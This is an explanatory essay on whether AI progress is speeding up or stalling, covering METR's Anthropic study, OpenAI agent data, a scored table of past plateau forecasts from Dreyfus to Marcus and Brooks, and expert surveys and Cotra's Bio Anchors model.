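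A METR study of Anthropic suggests that AI progress has sped up again. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company in 2026, examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff. They estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the estimate covers easily measured tasks and includes three unreleased models better than any available to the public. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

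The result depends partly on those unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's central estimate.

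Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the important evidence from the public report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Critics also point out that METR needs the company's cooperation to do such work. And Anthropic may have sped up partly by catching up with its rivals, so the industry's best models may not have improved any faster. The steady gain of 14 to 16 points a year on the ECI is consistent with that.

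Whether progress is speeding up or slowing down may also depend on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no equivalent of a temperature scale, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. A 10-point gain on the ECI in 2023 and another in 2026 need not be equal improvements in practice. METR's horizons grow exponentially when measured in hours but linearly when measured in doublings, and we can't tell from the data which measure is right. This weakens claims of both acceleration and slowdown, but not the claim that models are getting better, which only requires ranking them.

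Earlier reports of a slowdown had some basis, at least in pre-training. In late 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict unseen text after pre-training alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Prediction improved markedly from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI used only a small amount of test text, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. But if the figures are right, pre-training stalled for years while overall capability rose faster than before.

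Reinforcement learning may also yield less as companies spend more on it. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's measurements for late 2026 are too uncertain to test this forecast.

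### Do the gains carry over to ordinary work?

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so models improve most on what is easiest to measure. METR's November update included some work that requires judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers would reject about half of the programming solutions that pass SWE-bench, mostly for poor quality or for ignoring a project's conventions.

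OpenAI has published the most detailed record of how AI performs on real tasks, based on its own researchers' use of coding agents (models that carry out a series of steps on a computer by themselves). The technology writer Ramez Naam thought the first version of its chart, which covered January to July 2026, looked flat. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update that uses a revised method, shows clear gains from March to October. The first two rows of the table give its estimates of how often agents finished a task unaided. The last two rows are rough estimates, calculated by fitting the type of curve METR uses to those two results.

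| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, but at 80% it hardly changes. Two points are very few for fitting such a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range that OpenAI reported. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for impossible assignments and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. He too finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. Agents at OpenAI thus became much better at long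 tasks but still failed at many short ones.

Naam calculates that benchmarks would predict an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of about three, which Naam attributes to real work being messier than test problems. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give agents as the agents improved. If they now hand over harder ones, the figures understate progress.

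OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

Newer models help people more than older ones on at least some work. In an experiment described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months later. The Fable 5 group needed 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and a program's running time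 is the kind of result that a computer can check.

When programmers write code faster, the amount of finished software does not rise equally. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find users, and faster coding does little to speed up these steps.

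Tests built from whole jobs avoid part of this problem. The Remote Labor Index gives AI complete freelance projects and measures how many of the results a client would accept. In the table that accompanies Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model completes 41.3% of the projects, and the next best model listed completes 21.3%. Anthropic published these scores about its own product, and the model still fails at more than half of the projects. But it is hard to explain a score nearly twice as high on many kinds of paid work by progress in mathematics and code alone.

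## How have past predictions of a plateau fared?

People have predicted since the 1960s that AI would soon stop improving. It did largely stop twice, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. Several times since 2022, sceptics have correctly said that one method was weakening, but AI as a whole did not stall as they predicted. Optimists have been just as wrong about when advances would arrive.

Scoring these forecasts fairly requires the same information about each one: what the forecaster claimed and when, what would have shown the claim to be wrong, and what had happened by December 2026. Each forecast is scored as right, partly right, wrong or still open, based on the forecaster's original words. If the forecaster later said they had meant something narrower, the narrower claim is scored separately.

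### The early sceptics and the two AI winters

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in a 1965 paper for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. AI researchers at the time mostly wrote programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Dreyfus argued that people rely on bodily skill and a sense of what matters in a situation, and that nobody can write these out as rules. He expected progress to stall after the early successes on small, tidy problems.

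The stagnation Dreyfus predicted did come, but he had also cited the poor play of chess programs, and in 1967 one called Mac Hack beat him. Thirty years later Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Computers eventually learned to use language too, with neural networks instead of hand-written rules. Dreyfus was right about the method he criticised, but the title of his book made a broader claim about computers in general, which proved false.

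Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. A perceptron is the simplest kind of neural network. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it multiplies each by a weight and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold t:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

No choice of weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t makes a two-input perceptron switch on only when exactly one input is 1. It has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It has to switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then their sum is also greater than t, and the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1.

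Minsky and Papert's proofs about such networks were correct. But they wrongly doubted that networks with more layers would do much better; a second layer solves the problem above. According to *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, enthusiasm for neural networks cooled for more than a decade. Frank Rosenblatt, who had invented the perceptron, lost some of his funding. So the book helped cause a pause in research, and that pause seemed to confirm the book's doubts.

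The applied mathematician James Lighthill had a similar effect in Britain. In a 1973 report for the Science Research Council, he concluded that no part of AI had had the impact its researchers had promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so a program has to consider about 1.5 million (35⁴) sequences to look four moves ahead, and more than two trillion to look eight moves ahead. In a televised debate that year, Lighthill also argued that a general-purpose robot was not in prospect, and more than 50 years later nobody has built one.

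Britain then limited its AI funding to a few universities, and the American defence research agency DARPA withdrew much of its funding for open-ended research. Historians usually date this first AI winter from 1974 to 1980. It ended when companies found a use for expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules from specialists in one field. One of them, XCON, checked and completed computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company millions of dollars a year. Japan's government started a large AI programme, and Britain and the United States responded with their own.

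The second winter lasted from about 1987 to 1993. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases that their rules didn't cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, because ordinary workstations could do the job for less. The field recovered gradually as researchers turned to statistical methods that learn from data, often without calling their work AI, while computers became faster and the internet supplied more data. Confidence returned fully only after 2012, when deep networks became good at recognising objects in photographs.

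These were real stalls of about six years each, although useful research continued. Each time, the leading method had reached its limits, no replacement was ready, and funders withdrew.

### Aaronson's centuries

Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* in 2008 in reply to Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to transcend biology with the help of AI by about 2045. Aaronson did not expect this to happen before 2300. Two of his five reasons were about the difficulty of the task. Scientists could not yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to settle first, and his own experience of AI research, which included programming robot footballers at Cornell University, had given him the impression of an exciting field with a very long way to go. He said he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia if forced to guess, though he allowed for surprises.

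His other reasons were mostly about whether to spend time on the subject. He thought that a distant goal might turn out to be the wrong one, and that enough clever people were already thinking about the subject. He also mentioned the Doomsday Argument, statistical reasoning that casts doubt on the idea that humanity is at the very beginning of a long history.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, replied in the comments. He argued that nobody can predict when a fundamental breakthrough will come, so not knowing how to build AI is poor evidence that it is either near or far. When people don't know how to solve a problem, it feels very hard, and they mistake that feeling for evidence that the solution is far away. Scientists know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, so they have grounds for thinking that no clever shortcut exists, but they had no such knowledge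 of AI. Yudkowsky added that flight and atomic energy had looked 50 years away or impossible both a century and five years before they were achieved.

Another commenter, Michael Vassar, objected to the idea of a slog lasting millennia. He could think of only a few human goals that had taken centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, Aaronson said that his "uncertainty was in the exponent", meaning that he did not know roughly how many zeros the number of years until human-level AI would have. Taken literally, this implies a much shorter forecast than the one he gave. Suppose human-level AI will take between 10 and 10,000 years, and 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000 are equally likely. It then has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a century.

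In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson wrote that he had gone wrong by placing the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, not on those who predicted none. He had thought he was being radically uncertain, but in practice he had assumed that everything would stay much the same.

Aaronson also defended his younger self, arguing that hardly anyone, including most AI experts, foresaw how far neural networks would improve after 2012. Yudkowsky had not expected scaling to produce that improvement either. Kurzweil had done better, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson could not believe he had a sound method. In the comments, Misha Belkin, a specialist in learning theory, recalled that the theory of the time had suggested such progress should be impossible with any existing method. In 2014, Aaronson had wondered why nobody trained a chatbot on all the text on the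 internet, but he assumed the experts had a good reason.

Human-level AI has not arrived, so the forecast that it would take centuries could still prove right. But Aaronson changed his mind during the pandemic, when he saw what language models could do, and took a two-year position at OpenAI. His case matters here because he had predicted both that human-level AI was far off and that the century would be technologically mediocre. Yudkowsky's objection applies to anyone who still predicts that human-level AI is far off only because nobody knows how to build it.

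### Deep learning and the wall

People still disagree about what Marcus predicted in his March 2022 essay in Nautilus. He wrote that deep learning might already be running into scaling limits. He wrote that models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and that a Google paper had found that greater size made such models more fluent but no more trustworthy. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had asked GPT-3 to continue a story about someone who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 wrote that the person drinks it and dies. Marcus concluded that AI would need to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of ordinary software.

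GPT-4 came out a year later. OpenAI had again relied mainly on deep learning at a larger scale, and the model was much better at common-sense questions of this kind. The claim that deep learning was near its limits in 2022 was therefore wrong.

In a post on X, Marcus (2026) said that people misremember the essay, and that it was never about AI's upper limits but argued only that scaling language models would not be enough for AGI. He had given the same explanation in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, where he described the slogan in the title as his target. The essay does make this narrower argument, which has held up better. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, announced that the game was over and that only scale still mattered. No company has since reached human-level AI through scale alone, and the leading ones have added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and software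 tools.

Marcus counts Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code as the sort of hybrid he recommended, because its neural network uses ordinary programs. That description is fair, but the network learned to write and run code through deep learning, so the example also supports his critics. His narrower claim, about scaling alone, remains open because developers stopped relying only on scaling before anyone could see how far it would go.

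Marcus wrote in early 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, that the essay had come too soon because the world was not ready for it. Its forecast was also premature, since the returns to pre-training weakened only after GPT-4.

### The scaling wall of November 2024

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that the newest models were improving less than expected. Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* described insiders beginning to admit that extra power and data no longer brought the same gains. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said that the "bigger is better" approach had been bound to reach a limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by posting, "There is no wall."

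*The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) includes similar remarks from people with a financial stake in the industry. The investor Marc Andreessen had said that models were reaching the same ceiling. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pointed out that scaling laws are not laws of physics.

Past predictions of a plateau were largely right about pre-training. OpenAI's figures for text prediction, published two years later, show the same plateau, though it lasted only about three years.

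The reports were a poor guide to AI as a whole. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models two months earlier, and overall capability rose faster after that than before. Nadella had named extra computing time during reasoning as the next thing to scale. Marcus agreed that it would help for a while on some problems, but thought it was probably not enough. He noted that companies showed off gains in mathematics and coding, where they can generate huge numbers of verified answers, and doubted that this would work on open-ended real-world problems. Models still improve most where a computer can check the result, but Marcus underestimated how much they would gain there.

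GPT-5's release in August 2025 set off another round of plateau predictions. Marcus told Fortune (2025) that the model was "underwhelming", though not terrible, and that people had been led to expect a much bigger leap. This was a reasonable judgement of a product that, as he said, had been sold more or less as AGI. Other commentators compared GPT-5 with the promises about it rather than with GPT-4, and wrongly concluded that progress was nearly over. The Epoch Capabilities Index had risen somewhat more slowly than usual between o1 and GPT-5, but it returned to its usual pace afterwards.

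### Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, published *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) in March 2025, a sceptical forecast with an unusual number of checkable claims. He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. He thought the same pattern would continue through GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, with small conveniences and meaningless jumps on benchmarks.

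He was thinking of models improved by much larger pre-training, and he was roughly right about that part for GPT-5. He was wrong about its successors. Their text prediction improved, and GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which the best models had almost entirely failed six months earlier. That gain is hard to dismiss as meaningless, because it was large and came on unfamiliar problems.

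Ruthenis also predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise meaningfully beyond work that is easy to check. The evidence is mixed. Models did poorly on some of the work that required judgement in METR's late-2026 tests, but Claude Fable 5.2 completed far more of the Remote Labor Index's varied freelance projects than any other model listed.

Ruthenis's third checkable claim was that models were still as bad as GPT-3.5 at staying on course once a task became complex. The best time horizon METR measured then grew at least sixteenfold in about a year. He had partly anticipated this by arguing that METR's tasks were much cleaner than real work, and OpenAI's agents did still fail at many short research tasks in October 2026. But they became far better at the longer ones.

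Ruthenis was too optimistic on one point. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but Epoch didn't declare the benchmark's hardest problems exhausted until nine months later. He had also said in advance that AI solving mathematics might invalidate his other predictions, but completing a benchmark is very far from solving mathematics.

Ruthenis thought current methods were missing some ideas, but he did not expect a mediocre century. He guessed that someone would find those ideas within 5 to 15 years, probably in the 2030s, and that everyone would then die within a year by default.

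### Marcus's yearly lists

Marcus graded his own 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 and counted 16 as correct. Some of the ones he mentions are hard to get wrong. Many people would agree with almost any statement about diminishing returns, and whether GPT-5 was underwhelming is a matter of taste.

The prediction that AGI would not arrive in 2025 was clear and correct, but it provides little information about later years. Someone who predicts every January that AGI won't arrive that year, and sees it arrive in the twentieth year, has been right 95% of the time but wrong in the only year when a correct forecast would have been useful.

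Marcus predicted that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027, and that humanoid robots for the home would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. By the middle of that year, Brooks still knew of no demonstration in a realistically cluttered home, so the robot prediction was holding up. Marcus also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, but he allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, so no rise can refute the forecast. In June, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) still described the race for computing power as relentless and reported Marcus's view that it would eventually hit a wall.

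### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published dozens of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a certain year. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

This is mostly fair for physical technology. Brooks predicted that no laboratory would show a robot able to get around almost any American home before 2026, and none did. He also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, a claim that offended some readers at the time. According to Brooks, their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

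Whether Brooks was right about driverless cars depends on whether a service that relies on human help counts as driverless. He predicted that no taxi service without drivers would let passengers freely choose pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city before 2032. By 2025, Waymo's customers could order such a ride within its service areas. Brooks cites Waymo as an example of what he calls "hemming and hawing", his category for things that appear to have happened but with people helping behind the scenes.

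Waymo's cars do sometimes rely on human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars can treat these as stop signs, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person, and so many requests came at once that cars waited and blocked junctions. Still, the cars carry passengers without a driver, so it is reasonable to say that the 2032 date was wrong.

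Brooks's AI predictions are looser. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would carry stories that the era of deep learning was over. A few such articles would make that prediction correct, even though deep learning was about to have its greatest success. He also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that next big thing and admits that he was lucky with the date. But these models are deep learning, as he explains in the same review, so they can't be what comes after it. He did not foresee language models or, outside AI, the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 38% a year.

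Brooks compares today's AI methods to aircraft and human-level AI to the Moon. He argues that even 100 years of improvements to aircraft wouldn't get them to the Moon, and that human-level AI likewise requires someone to invent the equivalent of the rocket. He admits that he chose the analogy to fit a belief he already held, so it adds no evidence. He also expects current AI to transform the world about as much as flight did, which would not make for a mediocre century.

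### Optimists who were wrong

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. No machine came close to either prediction in that time.

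Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. According to Nautilus, AI had not replaced a single radiologist by March 2022. Marcus explained that most systems looked only at images, ignored the written notes about a patient, and made mistakes a radiologist would not, such as misreading dirt on an image. Hinton had drawn his conclusion about the whole job from the progress he expected on one task.

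Driverless cars had a similar problem with rare events. Elon Musk said in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Marcus describes a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of a road, so the driver had to take over. Waymo's service shows that the optimists were right to expect driverless cars but wrong by years about when they would arrive, a much smaller error than Simon's.

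Musk also predicted in 2024, as Marcus notes, that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful, saying in November 2024 that a glance at the rate of improvement suggested human-level AI by 2026 or 2027. His forecast is still unresolved.

### The scores

| Forecaster and date | Claim | What would have shown it wrong | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
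|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 and 1972 | Computers will stall far below human thought because they follow rules | Computers master skills such as chess and language | Rule-based AI stalled, but other methods mastered both | Partly right |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | More layers will probably not remove the limits of neural networks | Networks with more layers solve the same problems | They did | Wrong |
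| Lighthill, 1973 | No general-purpose robot is in prospect | Someone builds one in the following decades | Nobody has | Right |
| Aaronson, 2008 | Human-level AI is centuries or millennia away | It arrives this century | It has not arrived, but he changed his mind | Still open |
| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning is close to its limits | Larger models reason clearly better | GPT-4 did, a year later | Wrong |
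| Marcus, 2022 | Scaling alone will not produce AGI | A model reaches AGI through scaling alone | Developers added other methods | Still open |
| News reports, November 2024 | Progress in large models is levelling off | Capability keeps rising at least as fast | Pre-training gains were small for years, but overall progress was faster | Partly right |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | GPT-5 to GPT-6 will bring only minor gains | Large gains on unfamiliar problems | ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% | Wrong |
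| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Reinforcement learning will help little outside easily checked work | Clear gains in work that needs judgement | Gains in varied freelance work, but poor results on some tests of judgement | Partly right |
| Commentators, August 2025 | GPT-5 shows that progress is nearly over | Normal progress in the following year | The Epoch index rose 17 points in 13 months | Wrong |
| Marcus, for 2026 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | AGI by the end of 2027 | It has not arrived | Still open |
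| Brooks, 2018 | No laboratory robot can get around almost any home before 2026 | A convincing demonstration by then | None | Right |
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis with a free choice of stops before 2032 | Such a service in a major American city | Waymo offered one, with remote human help | Wrong on a plain reading |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do all human work by 1985 | They cannot by then | They could not | Wrong |
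| Minsky, 1970 | A machine has average human intelligence by 1978 | None has by then | None had | Wrong |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI makes new radiologists unnecessary by 2021 | Hospitals still need them | AI had replaced none by 2022 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Fewer by the end of that year | Tesla had none in service | Wrong |
| Musk, 2024 | AI is smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | It is not by then | It was not | Wrong |

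Sceptics were most accurate when they predicted that a particular method would disappoint or that robots would arrive late, and least accurate when they inferred from a method's limits that all of AI would stall. That inference was sound in 1974 and 1987, when researchers had nothing ready to replace the failing method and funders withdrew. It failed in 2024 because reasoning models were already on sale and investors kept funding AI. A weakening method therefore suggests a plateau mainly when there is no successor in sight or funding is about to run out.

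### Which errors people remember

The table can't show either side's success rate, because it contains forecasts that became famous, often for being wrong. People still quote Hinton on radiologists because he was so confident. Marcus's essay became well known partly because Altman, Musk and Yann LeCun publicly mocked it. Someone who correctly predicted moderate improvement in 2022 has probably attracted no attention.

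The dates people choose also make the pessimists look better. Optimists tend to name a year within their own careers, so their mistakes show up soon afterwards. Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia could not be proved wrong until human-level AI arrived, and if AI makes no progress, the guess will stay untested for a very long time. The table contains many failed optimists partly because they were willing to make predictions that could soon be checked.

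Vague forecasts can't be scored. Marcus wrote in 2022 that AI was still a long way from genuinely understanding human language, but he gave no test of genuine understanding, so any success can count as imitation. Hinton said in 2020 that deep learning would be able to do everything, but he gave no date, so his forecast can't be proved wrong either. *My AI Predictions for 2027* is a better model for sceptics. It forecasts, for example, that the market for AI companions will at least double, which readers can check against market figures.

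## How have expert surveys and forecasting models fared?

Organised forecasts are easier to judge fairly than famous predictions, because the organisers put the same question to many people and keep every answer. Most of these forecasts have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their dates for human-level AI cannot be judged yet, because it has not arrived and nearly all the dates are still in the future.

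### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its main question is when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest results, gives the median answers from all four surveys.

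| Year of survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 (published September 2026) | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait shortened by 27 years over the eight years after 2016. It would have shortened by only eight if the 2016 answer had been right. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Well-judged forecast dates should move later about as often as earlier, so a series that only moves earlier suggests the first answers were too cautious. Researchers may also have overreacted to chatbots, which the table can't rule out.

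The dates also depend on who is asked. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, before deep learning had spread through the field. The median answer was already between 2040 and 2050. The survey set a lower bar than AI Impacts does, since a machine only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

Wording affects forecasts even within one survey. As in 2023, researchers gave a much later date for the automation of every occupation than for the automation of every task. The median for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than for tasks. That makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers do not know why the difference is so large. People who picture a particular job may think of obstacles that they overlook when they picture "tasks" in general.

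The medians also depend partly on statistical judgement. Each researcher gives three points, for example a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Analysts fit a curve to each researcher's points, then combine the curves into one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that choices at both steps can change the median date.

For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The researchers responded in December 2024, so their answers don't reflect the progress of 2025 and 2026.

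The website Cybernews ran a more recent but much smaller survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% said that it required a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% of the respondents must believe that AGI needs a breakthrough and also that it is here or less than five years away.

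### Hanson's two to four centuries

Robin Hanson, the economist who had challenged Moravec, tried to get a date without asking anyone to predict one. He asked researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, on the reasonable assumption that people know their own field's past better than they know the future of AI. The usual answer was 5 to 10% of the way. At a constant pace, the whole distance then takes:

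20 years ÷ 0.10 = 200 years

20 years ÷ 0.05 = 400 years

This is probably the best argument for a date centuries away, since it at least rests on answers from specialists. It implies that a subfield covers only 2.5 to 5% of the distance in a decade. That is hard to reconcile with progress in programming, where METR's time horizon grew from a few minutes to a working day between 2023 and 2026.

The weakest step is assuming a constant pace. If each 20-year period brought twice as much progress as the one before, the rest would take roughly 50 to 65 years instead of centuries. Researchers also judged progress by the methods their own subfield was using. Deep learning then replaced the separate methods of vision, speech and translation within a few years, which nobody could have extrapolated from the history of any one of them. Nobody knows how much progress is needed in total, so "5% of the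 way" is only an impression.

Hanson's numbers look better for household robots. If human-level AI requires every subfield to reach human level, the slowest one determines the date, so his method could fail for language and still be roughly right overall. But human-level AI as defined here covers only intellectual work, which weakens that defence.

### Cotra's Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the most influential model of when human-level AI would arrive. People call it Bio Anchors because it uses biology to estimate how much compute such AI would require. One anchor is the computing power of a human brain. Another is all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them.

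The rest is division. Effective compute means the compute available for training, multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. If it grows by a constant factor each year, then:

years to wait = log(compute required ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's median was in the early 2050s. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) and concluded that she had been right about almost everything except the growth factor, which she had assumed was about 3.6 times a year. John Crox, using data from Epoch AI, put the actual figure at 10.7.

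Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra expected their efficiency to grow by 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a successful network from 2012 had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for AGI, with a halving about every 32 months, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found the obvious savings. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

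Alexander describes the gap between the models of 2020 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to grow a trillionfold | Arrival, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's growth rate | 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 13 | 2033 |
| Algorithms and compute corrected | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

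Cotra's own date is later than the one in the first row because she expected spending growth to slow as AI took up more of the economy. Crox put the newer growth figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got a date of 2030.

The evidence so far doesn't refute the 2050s date, though Alexander calls it implausible. Over five years, effective compute has grown faster than Cotra assumed, but only the arrival of AGI can show whether a trillionfold increase is enough.

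One reason to doubt that figure is Cotra's estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times worse than a brain. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that Cotra based this factor largely on comparisons between other machines and nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, those of 2040 will need about 3.5 billion times less compute than those of 2020. Cotra's method can't be measuring the algorithms if it gives the same answer for both years, so if the estimate of the requirement was roughly right, that was partly luck.

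Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection when the report appeared. He expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant long before the 2050s. Alexander replies that this hasn't happened, because progress still comes mainly from compute and better use of it. Some of his readers answered that reasoning models are such an approach, since they brought large gains that the report's model had no term for. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new approach. Yudkowsky's conclusion that 2050 was too late has held up better than Cotra's median.

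The model's forecast was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had used single values rather than ranges for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. With a realistic range for that rate alone, 2030 would have looked quite possible in 2020.

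### Experts against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events, typically a year or so ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and AI specialists predicted, among many other things, how well models would do on several benchmarks by 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts that also proved too low. Within a year models had exceeded the forecast for MMLU and far exceeded the one for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

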